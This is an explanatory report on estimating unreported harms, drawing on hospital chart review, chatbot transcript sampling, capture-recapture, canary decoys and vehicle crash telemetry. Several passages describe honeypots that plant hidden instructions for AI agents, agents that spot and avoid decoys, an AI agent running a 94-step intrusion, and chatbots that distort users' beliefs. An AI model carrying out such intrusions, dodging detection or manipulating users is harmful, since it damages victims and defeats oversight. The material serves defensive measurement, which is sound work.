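Researchers can look for unreported harm by drawing cases at random and examining each one. Selection does not depend on whether the victim noticed anything, so organisations with monitoring are no more likely to be included than others. The recording probability q then matters less than the *sensitivity* of the examination, which is the chance that it finds a harm that occurred. An analyst can compare groups fairly if the sensitivity is the same in each, even if it is well below 100%.

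### Harm that hospitals did not report

Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011) tested this approach against ordinary hospital reporting in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*. They randomly sampled 795 adult patients from three large American hospitals. Reviewers searched each patient's chart for "triggers", such as an abnormal lab result, an antidote or an order to stop a drug. A trigger doesn't prove harm, so reviewers looked further when they found one, and a physician then confirmed each case.

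The researchers compared this chart review with the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems and with an automated search of discharge codes. Together the three methods found 393 harmful events. Chart review accounted for 354 of them, the codes for 35 and voluntary reports for 4.

These figures add up to 393, so the paper seems to credit each event to only one method, and staff may also have reported some events that the reviewers found. But a fuller check at one hospital used the patients' entire health histories and found that chart review identified 94.9% of the patients who had suffered an event, the codes 5.8% and voluntary reports none.

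The three hospitals had invested heavily in patient safety, so they resembled the freight company more than the clinic. Their own charts contained evidence of harm, but most of it went unreported until someone systematically read a sample. Voluntary reports missed all 22 events in the two most severe categories.

All the researchers had ties to the institute that developed the chart review method, but a government study reached a similar conclusion. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) checked whether hospitals had recorded the harm events in a representative sample of patients on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people. According to HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, the hospitals' systems had captured only 14% of the events. Staff had not considered another 61% reportable, and they had not reported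 the remaining 25% even though they usually reported such events. Staff had reported 2 of the 18 events that caused death or permanent disability, according to HealthExec's *OIG*.

Hospitals captured a much higher share of harm events in a 2025 update. OR Manager's *Nearly half of hospital patient harm events go unreported, OIG reveals* (2025) reports that hospitals missed 49% of the 299 harm events in a sample of 770 Medicare patients. However, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* counts events that hospitals found through any surveillance system, not only incident reports. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, record reviews flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time monitoring flagged 40%. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from hospitals searching for harm, or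 from the wider definition, rather than from staff reporting more.

Teaching hospitals missed 62% of harm events, a larger share than other hospitals did, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. This seems to conflict with the idea that skilled organisations have more complete records, since teaching hospitals presumably have many specialists. HHS OIG suggested that teaching hospitals provide more complex care, which might make harm harder to recognise. Hospitals said 20% of the missed events were difficult to distinguish from the patient's underlying disease.

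HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported* estimates that state rules required hospitals to report 12% of harm events, but hospitals reported only 1%. In most of the unreported cases, the hospital's own incident system had not identified the event. HHS OIG's later study, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, found that hospitals also failed to report events they had captured, reporting only 5 of the 15 that they were required to report externally.

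### What researchers could sample for AI harms

A hospital chart has no exact equivalent for AI harms, but researchers could draw four kinds of sample.

| What researchers sample | Who must grant access | What they would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of AI agents and chatbots | The developer, or the company offering the product | Open-weight models on private computers, and effects outside the transcript |
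| Computers of small organisations | Each organisation | Intrusions that left no surviving traces, and AI's role in many others |
| Automated decisions | The lender, employer or agency | People who never applied, and cases with no agreed right answer |
| People or firms, through a survey | Each respondent | Harms that respondents have not noticed or traced to AI |

**Transcripts.** In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and two other institutions randomly sampled 1.5 million chatbot conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to act against their own values. A small language model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest.

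About 1 in 2,000 conversations (0.048%) contained signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief, for example by acting on a conspiracy theory that the chatbot had endorsed. In 0.018%, there were signs that a user had taken an action that did not reflect their values. Some users regretted sending messages that the chatbot had written for them.

The 95% confidence interval for the first figure is narrow, from 0.045% to 0.052%, but it covers only random sampling error. If the model wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 10,000, those errors would account for about a fifth of the first figure and more than half of the second. Other errors lower the figures. The screening missed roughly a tenth of the relevant conversations, and a user who comes to regret the chatbot's advice may never return to say so. Sharma and colleagues think their estimates are probably lower bounds.

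Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for such harm received more approving ratings than average. A database built from user complaints would probably miss many of these cases, because the people affected were often pleased with the conversation.

Researchers could audit agent transcripts in the same way, but outsiders would need the developer's permission or a law that gave them access.

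An agency could draw small organisations, such as clinics, shops and manufacturers, at random from a business register and offer each a free forensic examination. Comparing what the investigators found with what the organisations already knew would give the detection rate, which surveys can't measure. But if a clinic's computers overwrite their logs within days, a visit a month after an intrusion would come too late. The investigators might have to install monitoring first and wait for new intrusions. Some organisations would also refuse, and those that suspect a problem may be more or less willing to take part than others.

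**Automated decisions.** In the earlier example, a lender's faulty model raised the refusal rate in one district from 20% to 25%. If the lender still has the old model, an auditor can run both models on the same random sample of applications. In the simplest case, the auditor would find about 50 applicants in every 1,000 whom only the new model refused, and could name them. Without the old model, the auditor could compare about 1,100 decisions from before the change with 1,100 from after it. That would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, although a change in the applicants might also have affected the refusal rate.

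**Surveys.** Researchers can survey victims without any company's cooperation. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys, together with data from AI companies, for harms too private or diffuse for incident reports and for harms that are already widespread, such as sexual deepfakes. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) uses surveys of victims of technology-facilitated sexual violence alongside the AI Incident Database and other sources. Other surveys measure exposure instead of harm. Mengesha and colleagues cite an October 2025 survey which found that 35% of American adults under 50 used AI tools for mental health support at least weekly.

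Some questionnaires, however, do not sample a population. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 reports through a form. The reports can show what such harms are like but not how common they are. The form also had a version for people describing what happened to someone else, which is useful because a person with a delusion may not recognise the harm, but a sister or a friend might. A random survey could likewise ask about respondents' relatives.

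Surveys can also overrepresent people who are good at noticing harm. *Understanding Human and Interface Design Factors in Canadian Cybercrime Reporting* (2026) found that victims had difficulty recognising that they were victims, which kept them from reporting. Its online sample was more technically literate than the general population, so the problem may be worse than it appeared.

### How large a sample must be

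If a harm affects a share p of cases, the chance that a random sample of n cases contains no affected cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. Estimating p takes many more cases. For a margin of error e, expressed as a fraction of p, the sample size needed at 95% confidence is roughly (1.96/e)² × (1 − p)/p.

| Aim | Harm affects 1 in 100 | Harm affects 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
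| 95% chance of including at least one case | 300 | 30,000 |
| Estimate the rate to within 50% either way | 1,500 | 154,000 |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% either way | 9,500 | 960,000 |

These sample sizes assume that the examination finds every harm. If it finds only half, the samples must be about twice as large, and the analyst must double the measured rate. She can make that correction only if she knows what share of harms the examination finds, which is why Classen and colleagues checked one hospital's charts a second time in more detail.

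Random checks of organisations are realistic only when the harm is fairly common, because nobody is likely to pay for forensic examinations of 30,000 clinics, even though a language model can read 30,000 transcripts. In the running example, 2% of well-defended organisations and 6% of poorly defended ones suffer a harm each year. Thorough checks of about 375 organisations from each group would have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. They would typically find 7 or 8 victims in the first group and 22 or 23 in the second, which puts the groups in the correct order. The incident record and even a perfect victim survey put them in the wrong order. The British government's survey of security breaches covers more firms than these checks would, but it uses phone interviews, which cost far less than forensic examinations.

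A simple random sample is likely to miss harm that is extremely rare. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found four intrusions, so a random sample of 1.5 million would almost certainly have contained none. Auditors can instead sample the riskiest transcripts, such as those of agents with internet access, at a higher rate than the rest, then weight the results to correct for the difference.

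The light sample is still necessary to find what the risk filter missed, but it can be uninformative. Anthropic's filter set aside about 472 million transcripts. If auditors read 30,000 of those at random and found no harm, they could be fairly confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, which would still allow for up to about 47,000 cases.

### Estimating a total from two incomplete lists

*Capture-recapture* is a cheaper method that uses lists someone has already compiled. It comes from counting animals. Suppose a biologist catches 100 fish in a pond, tags them and releases them. A week later she catches 80 fish, of which 20 have tags. A quarter of the second catch was tagged, so the 100 tagged fish are probably about a quarter of the pond's fish, which makes 400 in all. In general,

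N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two lists, m is the number of cases on both and N is the estimated total. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) cites studies that used the method to estimate how many cases a cancer registry had missed and how many people in Portugal had tuberculosis.

The formula assumes that appearing on one list does not make a case more likely to appear on the other. Unequal detection violates this assumption. Suppose, as in the worked example on counts and rates, that two databases each have a 50% chance of recording a harm to a well-defended organisation and a 3% chance of recording a harm to a poorly defended one, and that they record harms independently within each group.

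| | Well-defended | Poorly defended | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual harms | 20 | 600 | 620 |
| Expected entries in each database | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| Expected entries in both databases | 5 | 0.54 | 5.54 |
| Estimate from the formula | 20 | 600 | 142 |

An analyst who applied the formula to the whole record would estimate 28 × 28 ÷ 5.54, or about 142 harms, less than a quarter of the true number. The databases overlap a good deal because both contain the same easily recorded victims, and the analyst would take the overlap as a sign that the databases are fairly complete. When both databases have the same biases, the estimate divided by the true total is (average q)² ÷ average of q², which is below 1 whenever q differs between harms.

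Splitting the data by level of defence gives the right totals, 20 and 600, when the formula uses expected counts. In practice it would be unreliable, because the expected overlap among poorly defended victims is only about half a case. In 58% of such comparisons, the databases would share no cases and the formula would divide by zero. With 18 entries in each database, one shared case would give an estimate of 324 and two would give 162. At a recording probability of 3%, an expected overlap of even ten cases would require about 11,000 harms instead of 600.

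Splitting the data also can't reveal harms that nobody noticed. The table assumes that the databases are independent within each group, but neither database can contain a harm that its victim didn't notice. If victims detect harms at the rates used earlier, 80% for the well-defended and 10% for the poorly defended, and the databases are independent only for noticed harms, the expected overlap rises to 6.25 in the first group and 5.4 in the second. The formula then gives 16 and 60, which are exactly the numbers of noticed harms. Capture-recapture with two lists of public reports therefore misses unnoticed harms, just as a victim survey does.

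The method works much better if one of the two lists includes the same share of harms from each group. Suppose a developer searches its logs and finds 10% of harms in each group, whether or not the victims noticed. Its list would have 62 cases, and on average 2.8 of them would also be among the 28 in a public database. The formula gives 28 × 62 ÷ 2.8 = 620, the true total, although the public database is as skewed as before. The estimate would still be rough with so little overlap, since two shared cases would give 868 and three would give 579. The developer would also have to match its cases to public entries, which often omit the name of the AI's developer.

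### Why comparing AI databases gives too low a total

The existing AI incident databases are poorly suited to capture-recapture because they share sources. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the AIID and the OECD's monitor both aggregate news reports, so one widely read story can reach both. Databases also take cases from each other. Agarwal and Nene found that AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the AIID's 657 incidents by May 2024.

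When two incident databases draw on the same newspapers, they overlap more, which lowers the estimate of total incidents. At best, the estimate would approximate the number of incidents that such newspapers cover. A large overlap between the AIID and the OECD's monitor would therefore not show that either is close to complete.

Adding another database that relies on publicity would not solve this. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects failures of AI agents, acknowledges that its counts "track who publishes" and cannot be used to estimate how often failures occur. One research site supplies the largest block of its records.

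Errors in matching entries can push the estimate in the other direction. To merge the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, Allmendinger and colleagues first joined records that shared a news article or an AIID number. They then had a language model compare similar records dated within 45 days of each other, and told it to keep records apart when unsure, because a wrong merge would erase an incident. That rule is sensible for building a list of incidents, but if an analyst used the merged data for capture-recapture and the model had missed half of the true matches, the estimate would be twice as high.

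Other studies that combine databases do not show the overlap. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 incidents involving children, with 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. These numbers add up to the total, so each incident is counted under only one database even if several recorded it. Listing every database that contains each incident would at least let other researchers measure how much the databases depend on one another.

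## Measuring attacks and detection with canaries

Capture-recapture needs at least one list that doesn't depend on what victims noticed, and developers' logs cover only the developers' own models. A *canary* is a decoy file, login or computer that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch, so any contact with it suggests an attack. Canaries can help provide a list of the intruders those logs miss. Researchers who place them across many networks can measure how often attackers arrive. They can also measure how often an organisation notices attackers by staging harmless imitations of intrusions and seeing whether anyone responds.

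### Attacks counted from a block of internet addresses

Moore, Voelker and Savage (2001), in *Inferring Internet Denial-of-Service Activity*, counted denial-of-service attacks, which flood a computer with so much traffic that it can't serve its users. Attackers often hide their location by putting a random false return address on each packet of data. The victim's computer automatically sends its replies to these addresses, which are scattered across the internet. Moore and colleagues recorded the replies that reached one lightly used block containing 1/256 of all internet addresses. Because the false addresses were random, these replies were a random sample of all the victim's replies. If a victim answered 256,000 packets, about 1,000 replies would reach the block.

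Researchers counted 12,805 attacks on more than 5,000 computers in three recordings of about a week each, without needing any victim to notice or report an attack. The targets included Amazon and Hotmail, but 11% to 15% of the attacks in each recording hit home computers on dial-up or broadband connections. Addresses in Romania received nearly as many attacks as those ending in ".com".

The count is probably too low because it leaves out attacks that did not use random return addresses. Moore and colleagues also ignored any attack that lasted less than a minute or produced fewer than 100 replies to their block. They warn that large shopping sites may be more likely to have software that limits replies, which would make attacks on them look smaller, so in this case better defences would make a victim less visible.

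The method doesn't work for intrusions, because an intruder needs to receive the victim's replies and so can't use random return addresses. Researchers instead have to plant something for intruders to find.

### Decoy servers for AI agents

In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) of Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, set up deliberately vulnerable servers as decoys to find AI agents among ordinary attackers. The servers were at ten internet addresses in various countries. To attract attackers, the researchers gave the servers sensitive-sounding names and listed them on search engines that hackers use.

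The servers' welcome messages, files and responses to commands contained hidden instructions addressed to a language model. One was to name the first US president. An ordinary attack script can't do this, but a language model or a person can. Reworr and Volkov measured response times to tell models from people. Their own test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Speed alone would not have identified agents, because most scripts also responded that quickly.

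In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 interactions, of which eight came from potential AI agents. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a post about the project, says that only one of the eight passed both tests. Another often had more than ten seconds between commands and probably came from a person who had followed the hidden instructions.

By December 2025, Palisade Research's public dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 interactions and 14 potential agents, three of which had passed both tests. The 14 detections came from only seven internet addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 attackers.

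An interaction is an attempt to engage with a server, and a single address made 156,368 of them, so it would be wrong to conclude that agents carry out about one attack in a million. The count of detected agents also misses those that ignore the hidden instructions. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) write in *Say Shibboleth* that developers increasingly train and build agents to resist such instructions, so the number of detections could stay flat even as the number of agents grows.

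Pasquini and colleagues designed decoys that help identify which model an agent uses, without relying on the agent to obey hidden instructions. For example, a decoy service might release fake credentials only after the visitor writes a short record of a software change, which different models word differently. In laboratory tests with 15 candidate models, the system identified the right one about 90% of the time. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, their writing still provided useful evidence. This could help attribute attacks, but a real attacker might use a model that the researchers had not included, and someone still has to install the decoy and interpret the results.

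Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs a decoy network called MadPot with tens of thousands of sensors. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes a visitor that performed 94 actions on one decoy without a syntax error. *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says the visitor also tried five ways of moving test data and switched whenever one failed. AWS concluded that the visitor was an AI agent.

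According to the same report, attempts to exploit flaws in AI software triggered MadPot's decoys about 689,000 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million times in the third. Ordinary scripts, rather than AI, may have carried out many of these attacks. The total also depends on how many decoys AWS was running. If AWS had tripled the number, hits per decoy would have risen threefold instead of ninefold. The median time before an attack reached a new decoy fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. This is a better sign that attacks became faster, because adding decoys would not by itself shorten that time.

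Decoy credentials can reveal a theft even when the thief uses them somewhere else. hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, placed fake cloud credentials on a small group of decoy machines. Over six days, one operator stole 53 of them and tried each one on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds of stealing it. The operator seems to have used a simple script, so neither the speed nor the choice of target shows that an AI agent was involved.

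### Estimating a rate from decoys

The location of a decoy determines what it measures. A decoy server on the open internet records attempted attacks, most of which might fail against a real organisation. A decoy file among a clinic's own documents records intruders who have already got in, so its count is closer to the harm rate.

To estimate a rate for clinics in general, researchers would have to choose the clinics at random. If intruders touch decoys at k of n clinics in a year, the estimated rate is k/n. If there are no hits, the rate could still be above zero. The earlier formula for random samples then gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, of

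p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With no hits at 300 clinics, researchers could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 1%. If each decoy caught only half of intruders, that upper limit would be about 2%. Palisade's ten addresses were too few for a useful limit. Even if they had been a random sample and no agent had appeared, the limit would have been 26%.

Decoy accounts can reveal website breaches that are missing from incident records. UC San Diego's *Computer Scientists Develop Simple Tool to Detect Website Data Breach* (2017) describes Tripwire, a program that opened accounts at about 2,300 sites. Each account had its own email address and used the same password as that email account. If someone logged in to the email account, the password had probably leaked from the site.

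Over 18 months, the researchers found breaches at 19 sites, or 0.8%. Allowing for chance, the rate at similar sites was probably between 0.5% and 1.3%. To check for leaks from the email provider, they created more than 100,000 email accounts that they never used on any website, and nobody broke into them. By the 3/n rule, the background rate of break-ins was below about 3 in 100,000, so false alarms are unlikely to explain any of the 19 cases.

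The result is equivalent to breaches at about 0.55% of sites a year, or 5.5 million per billion sites, and the sample included only sites where visitors can open an account. One of the researchers suggested that tens of millions of websites could be breached each year, since there are over a billion in total, but that seems too high given this rate.

Sophos' *Simple research tool detects 19 unknown data breaches* (2017) reports that 16 of the 19 breaches were previously unknown to the public. The other three had shown minor signs of a breach, and one was confirmed during the study. The public had confirmation of only 1 in 19 cases, or about 5%, though with so few cases the true share could be as high as a quarter.

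When the researchers warned the sites, none of them told their customers. Detection by an outsider was not enough to make these cases public.

Popular sites were about as likely to be breached as unpopular ones, but in the British government's survey, large firms were more likely than small ones to report an attack. Better detection at large firms could explain some of that difference. However, Tripwire found too few breaches to rule out a moderate effect of popularity, and a popular website doesn't always belong to a large firm.

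### Testing whether an organisation notices

A planted test event measures detection more directly. With permission, a tester might put a file of invented patient records on a clinic's computer and copy it to an outside machine at 3 a.m. The tester would then wait 30 days to see whether anyone at the clinic noticed. Repeating the test at many randomly chosen clinics would give an estimate of their detection rate.

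Some security teams already test their own systems in a similar way. The newsletter tl;dr sec describes an approach that injects synthetic events to find security controls that have stopped working without anyone noticing. To measure detection, the tester would also have to check whether a person understood the alert, not just whether it appeared. OpenAI's staff did not understand the significance of alerts that their tools raised before the Hugging Face intrusion.

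The imitation must also resemble the harm in question. If the tester copies far more data than a real intruder would, the test will overstate how often real intrusions are detected. Staff who know the date will watch more carefully than usual, so the organisation could agree to a test at an unspecified time in the next year.

### Reweighting the record

The recording probability q is the detection rate from test events multiplied by the share of noticed harms that reach the record, which a victim survey could measure. In the earlier example, q is 80% × 10/16 = 0.50 for well-defended organisations and 10% × 18/60 = 0.03 for poorly defended ones.

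The analyst can then divide each group's entries by its q:

10/0.50 + 18/0.03 = 20 + 600 = 620 harms.

Counting each entry from a well-defended organisation as two harms, and each entry from a poorly defended one as about 33, recovers the true total.

A small error in q therefore changes the estimate much more when q is low. If the analyst uses 0.02 instead of 0.03 for the poorly defended group, the second term becomes 900. The same one-percentage-point error in the first group would change its estimate only from 20 to 20.4.

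The table shows how much the estimate for the poorly defended group depends on the number of tests, assuming the analyst knows that exactly 30% of noticed harms reach the record.

| Organisations that noticed the test | Plausible detection rate (95% confidence) | Estimated harms behind the 18 entries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | 8.2% to 12.0% | 500 to 730 |
| 10 of 100 | 4.9% to 17.6% | 340 to 1,220 |
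| 0 of 50 | 0% to 6% | At least 1,000, with no upper limit |

The number of entries also varies by chance, so even if q were exactly 0.03, 18 entries would be consistent with about 360 to 950 harms.

Poorly defended organisations have a harm rate of 9% if q is 0.02 and 6% if q is 0.03, compared with 2% for well-defended ones. Reweighting can therefore correct the ranking of the two groups even when it gives only a rough estimate of the total number of harms.

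Requiring consent can bias the measured detection rate. Testers need permission because an unannounced test could lead a clinic to shut down its computers or call the police, but organisations that agree may be better at detection than those that refuse. Suppose half of the poorly defended organisations agree and notice 17% of tests, while the other half would have noticed 3%. The average is 10%, but the testers would measure 17% and estimate about 350 harms instead of 600.

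Tripwire avoided this problem because its researchers opened accounts without asking the sites. They decided not to name the sites they had found, since the sites had not volunteered and could face legal and financial consequences. Withholding names seems a fair compromise when researchers only open ordinary accounts, but an imitation intrusion could disrupt a clinic's work even if the testers never named the clinic.

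### Agents that recognise decoys

A capable agent may recognise a decoy and avoid it. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an AI hacking tool identified open-source decoy systems in 97% of cases when its instructions included specific clues, but in only 19% without them. If agents avoided every decoy they recognised, 100 recorded visits would represent about 3,300 agents in the first case and 123 in the second. Visit counts are therefore hard to interpret without regular tests of how often current agents avoid decoys.

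For now, AI models often fall for decoys, according to research by two security companies, Horizon3 and Ensign InfoSecurity, reported in *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* (Chee, 2026). In tests by Tracebit (2026), which supplies canaries, a combination of deceptive methods increased the average time an agent running on Astra spent on an attack from 9 minutes to 81. The number of objectives it completed per run fell from 2.4 to 1.1.

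Tracebit also found that agents abandoned real targets after reading a fake security report that labelled them as canaries. Attackers' suspicion of decoys can protect an organisation, but it makes decoys less useful for measuring attacks. If attackers avoid clinics they expect to have canaries, the number of canary hits will understate how often they attack other clinics.

Canaries also can't detect harms that occur without a break-in. When a lender's faulty model rejects a good applicant or a chatbot gives bad advice, nobody touches a decoy. Random audits are better suited to these harms.

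### Placing canaries at small organisations

Canaries will do little to correct the record, and may make it slightly worse, if they go mainly to organisations that already have security teams. Suppose a canary catches 40% of intrusions, including some the victim would otherwise have missed, and victims disclose these as often as other intrusions they notice. If only the well-defended organisations in the worked example install canaries, their share of the record rises from 36% to 38%. If only the poorly defended organisations install them, the well-defended share falls to 11%.

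Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has been testing decoys with 121 organisations and 14 suppliers. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports that the agency found that beginners struggle to choose among products, and that badly configured decoys can miss attacks and create a false sense of security. GBHackers reports that the NCSC intends simple digital tripwires and decoy data for all organisations, while decoy servers, which are used to study attackers, are meant for those with mature security operations. The simple kind would suit the clinic, but someone would still need to install the decoys and respond to alerts.

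A company that hosts the clinic's email and files could do both. It could add a decoy file and a fake login to every small customer's account by default, with an option to decline. Alerts would go to the company's own analysts, or to a public body that served several hosting companies. SecurityWeek's *AWS Using MadPot Decoy System to Disrupt APTs, Botnets* explains that AWS already uses what it learns from MadPot to protect its customers. One of Tripwire's creators suggested that any major email provider could offer a service like Tripwire.

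When an alert proved genuine, an analyst would phone the clinic, ask whether it had already noticed anything and then explain what had happened. From the answers, the host could calculate a detection rate for real intrusions without running a separate test. It could publish the number of accounts with decoys, the number of intrusions and the share that customers had already noticed, grouped by customer size and level of monitoring.

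A host would have to deal with false alarms, since an employee or a backup program might open a decoy file. If 6% of 10,000 customers suffered an intrusion each year and decoys caught 40% of the intrusions, the host would get 240 genuine alerts a year. It would also get 500 false alarms if 5% of customers had one each. Fake logins would probably cause fewer false alarms, because ordinary software has no reason to try them. The host would also need to test its decoys occasionally by triggering them, because a broken decoy looks the same as one that no intruder has touched.

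A host could place decoys only in the systems it runs. If the clinic kept its patient files on its own computer, an intruder could copy them without encountering the decoy in its email account. A public body could offer to install decoys on such computers, but clinics would again have to agree to take part.

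## Requiring logs and telemetry

A law can require companies to keep records that reveal a harm even if the victim doesn't notice it. Some of these records are *telemetry*, data that a system automatically records and sends about its own operation. For example, a car may send its manufacturer a signal when an airbag inflates. Since 2021, American carmakers have had to report certain crashes involving automated driving, and most of their reports on driver assistance systems begin with telemetry.

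### Which crashes carmakers must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires these reports under its Standing General Order. The order covers automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance systems. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions, as in a driverless taxi. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot or Ford's BlueCruise, controls steering and speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over.

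Only companies that NHTSA names have to report, and NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) puts their number at 106. These companies must report a crash if a Level 2 or automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash was serious enough. For Level 2 systems, that means someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, companies must also report tow-aways and many crashes that only damaged property.

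NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, some of which they previously had to report within one day. They no longer have to report a Level 2 crash that led only to a tow-away, or a bump from another vehicle that did less than $1,000 of damage to a driverless car. These changes may explain part of the fall in driverless crashes per million miles that Mengesha and colleagues calculated for 2025.

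A company's duty to report a crash starts when it receives "notice" of it, which can be information from any source. The company doesn't have to verify that information before reporting, or collect any itself. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* therefore warns that a maker with advanced telemetry may report more crashes than one without it because it learns of more. A maker with little telemetry may hear of a crash only if the owner gets in touch, and may never learn that the system was on unless the owner mentions it. NHTSA says the data "should not be assumed to be statistically representative of all crashes".

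Companies also don't have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars travel, so the reports alone can't be used to calculate crash rates. In 2026, NHTSA declined to add mileage to the requirements because it uses the order as an early warning of defects, not to compare manufacturers.

### Why Tesla files most of the reports

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, examined the Level 2 reports from July 2021 to December 2025 and found that Tesla had filed 2,439 of them, about 85% of the total (NTSB, 2026). No other carmaker had filed more than 99, and nine had filed fewer than ten each. The NTSB's figures imply that telemetry was the source of only about a quarter of the other carmakers' reports, compared with 83% of Tesla's.

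Two crashes in early 2024 show how a maker without suitable telemetry can miss a death. In February, a Ford using BlueCruise hit a stationary car in San Antonio and killed its driver. Ford learned of the crash almost two weeks later from an online forum post. In March, another Ford using BlueCruise hit a stopped car in Philadelphia, and two people died. Ford learned of that crash a month later, when the NTSB contacted it.

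Both cars had been sending data to Ford. The San Antonio car recorded its last sample six seconds before the impact. Ford had designed its telemetry to evaluate its systems, not to find crashes, and the data did not show whether the airbags had inflated. The Philadelphia car automatically called the emergency services about two seconds after the crash, but the crash data it sent Ford did not show whether BlueCruise was on.

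Telemetry lets a manufacturer detect a crash without hearing from the victim. If the car reports the crash automatically, an injured driver doesn't need to know whom to contact, or even be conscious. This should reduce the advantage of victims who are good at complaining. But whether a crash enters the record then depends heavily on which company made the car, and the record overrepresents the makers with the best telemetry.

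It is hard to say how much of Tesla's 85% share of the reports is due to its telemetry. Leaving out every report that began with telemetry lowers that share to just over half. This probably overcorrects, because customers would have told Tesla about some of those crashes anyway. Tesla's drivers may also use driver assistance for more miles than others, which would raise its share.

Tesla's telemetry may make it overrepresented in crash reports, but its system may also have been more dangerous. NHTSA investigated Autopilot and found that it did too little to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) says that Tesla's telemetry does not fully explain the difference in crash reports between Autopilot and its competitors.

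### What Tesla's telemetry misses

NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024, after Tesla had recalled about two million cars. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), investigators reviewed 956 crashes. They excluded 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was otherwise unrelated to the investigation. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something an attentive driver would have had time to react to.

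NHTSA also found that Tesla did not know about every Autopilot crash, or even every severe one. A car can send data after a crash only if it has a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna. Tesla also received data mainly from crashes that set off an airbag, a seat belt tensioner or a similar device. Airbags deployed in only 18% of the crashes that American police recorded in 2021. That figure covers all makes of car, and seat belt tensioners may fire when airbags do not, so Tesla's telemetry may catch more than 18% of its cars' crashes. NHTSA still considers crashes that set off any of these devices a minority.

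The airbag threshold probably also affects which victims get recorded. A car can badly injure a cyclist without hitting anything hard enough to inflate an airbag. Tesla's telemetry also detects a crash when the bonnet lifts to protect a pedestrian, but if no safety device is triggered, the company depends on someone reporting the crash, and the cyclist is unlikely to know whether Autopilot was on.

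Even with access to many of Tesla's logs and videos, the investigators could not always establish what had happened. They classed 131 of the 956 crashes as indeterminate, including four fatal ones.

Telemetry also doesn't guarantee a prompt or informative report. In a later letter, NHTSA asked Tesla to explain the time between certain crashes and its reports on them. Companies can also ask the agency not to publish the software version, the description of the crash, or whether the car was in conditions it was designed for. The trade news site Electrek has been matching Tesla's redacted reports to fatal crashes that the press covered as ordinary accidents. Tesla and NHTSA knew that a driver assistance system had been in use, but a volunteer who collects incidents from the news would have had no reason to submit these crashes.

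### Making telemetry compulsory

Under the current order, a carmaker can reduce the number of crashes it must report by collecting less data. *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program*, from the consumer organisation Consumer Reports, criticised the 2025 revision for doing little about underreporting. In comments to NHTSA, Consumer Reports (2026) proposed that any maker technically able to receive data or monitor its cars be required to find and report crashes. That would cover Ford, whose cars were already sending data, but it would give other makers a reason not to install the equipment.

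The NTSB's proposal avoids this incentive. It recommends that NHTSA require every new car with a Level 2 system to notify its maker automatically of reportable crashes. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) also recommends that these cars record when the system was available, when it was on and what alerts it gave. Police and investigators could then establish whether the system contributed to a crash, which is difficult when each maker decides what to record.

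In May 2026 NHTSA decided to leave the order unchanged for now. It replied to critics that "notice" already includes information from any source, not only telemetry. That is true, but a broad definition doesn't help if no information reaches the company. NHTSA does check police reports, news stories and complaints for crashes that companies should have reported. It also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, so it could still adopt the NTSB's proposal.

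The reporting itself takes little work. NHTSA estimates that all the companies together spend 19,208 hours a year on it, which is about ten full-time jobs. Victims do none of this work. The estimate doesn't include the cost of fitting telemetry to cars that lack it.

### AI logging duties in December 2026

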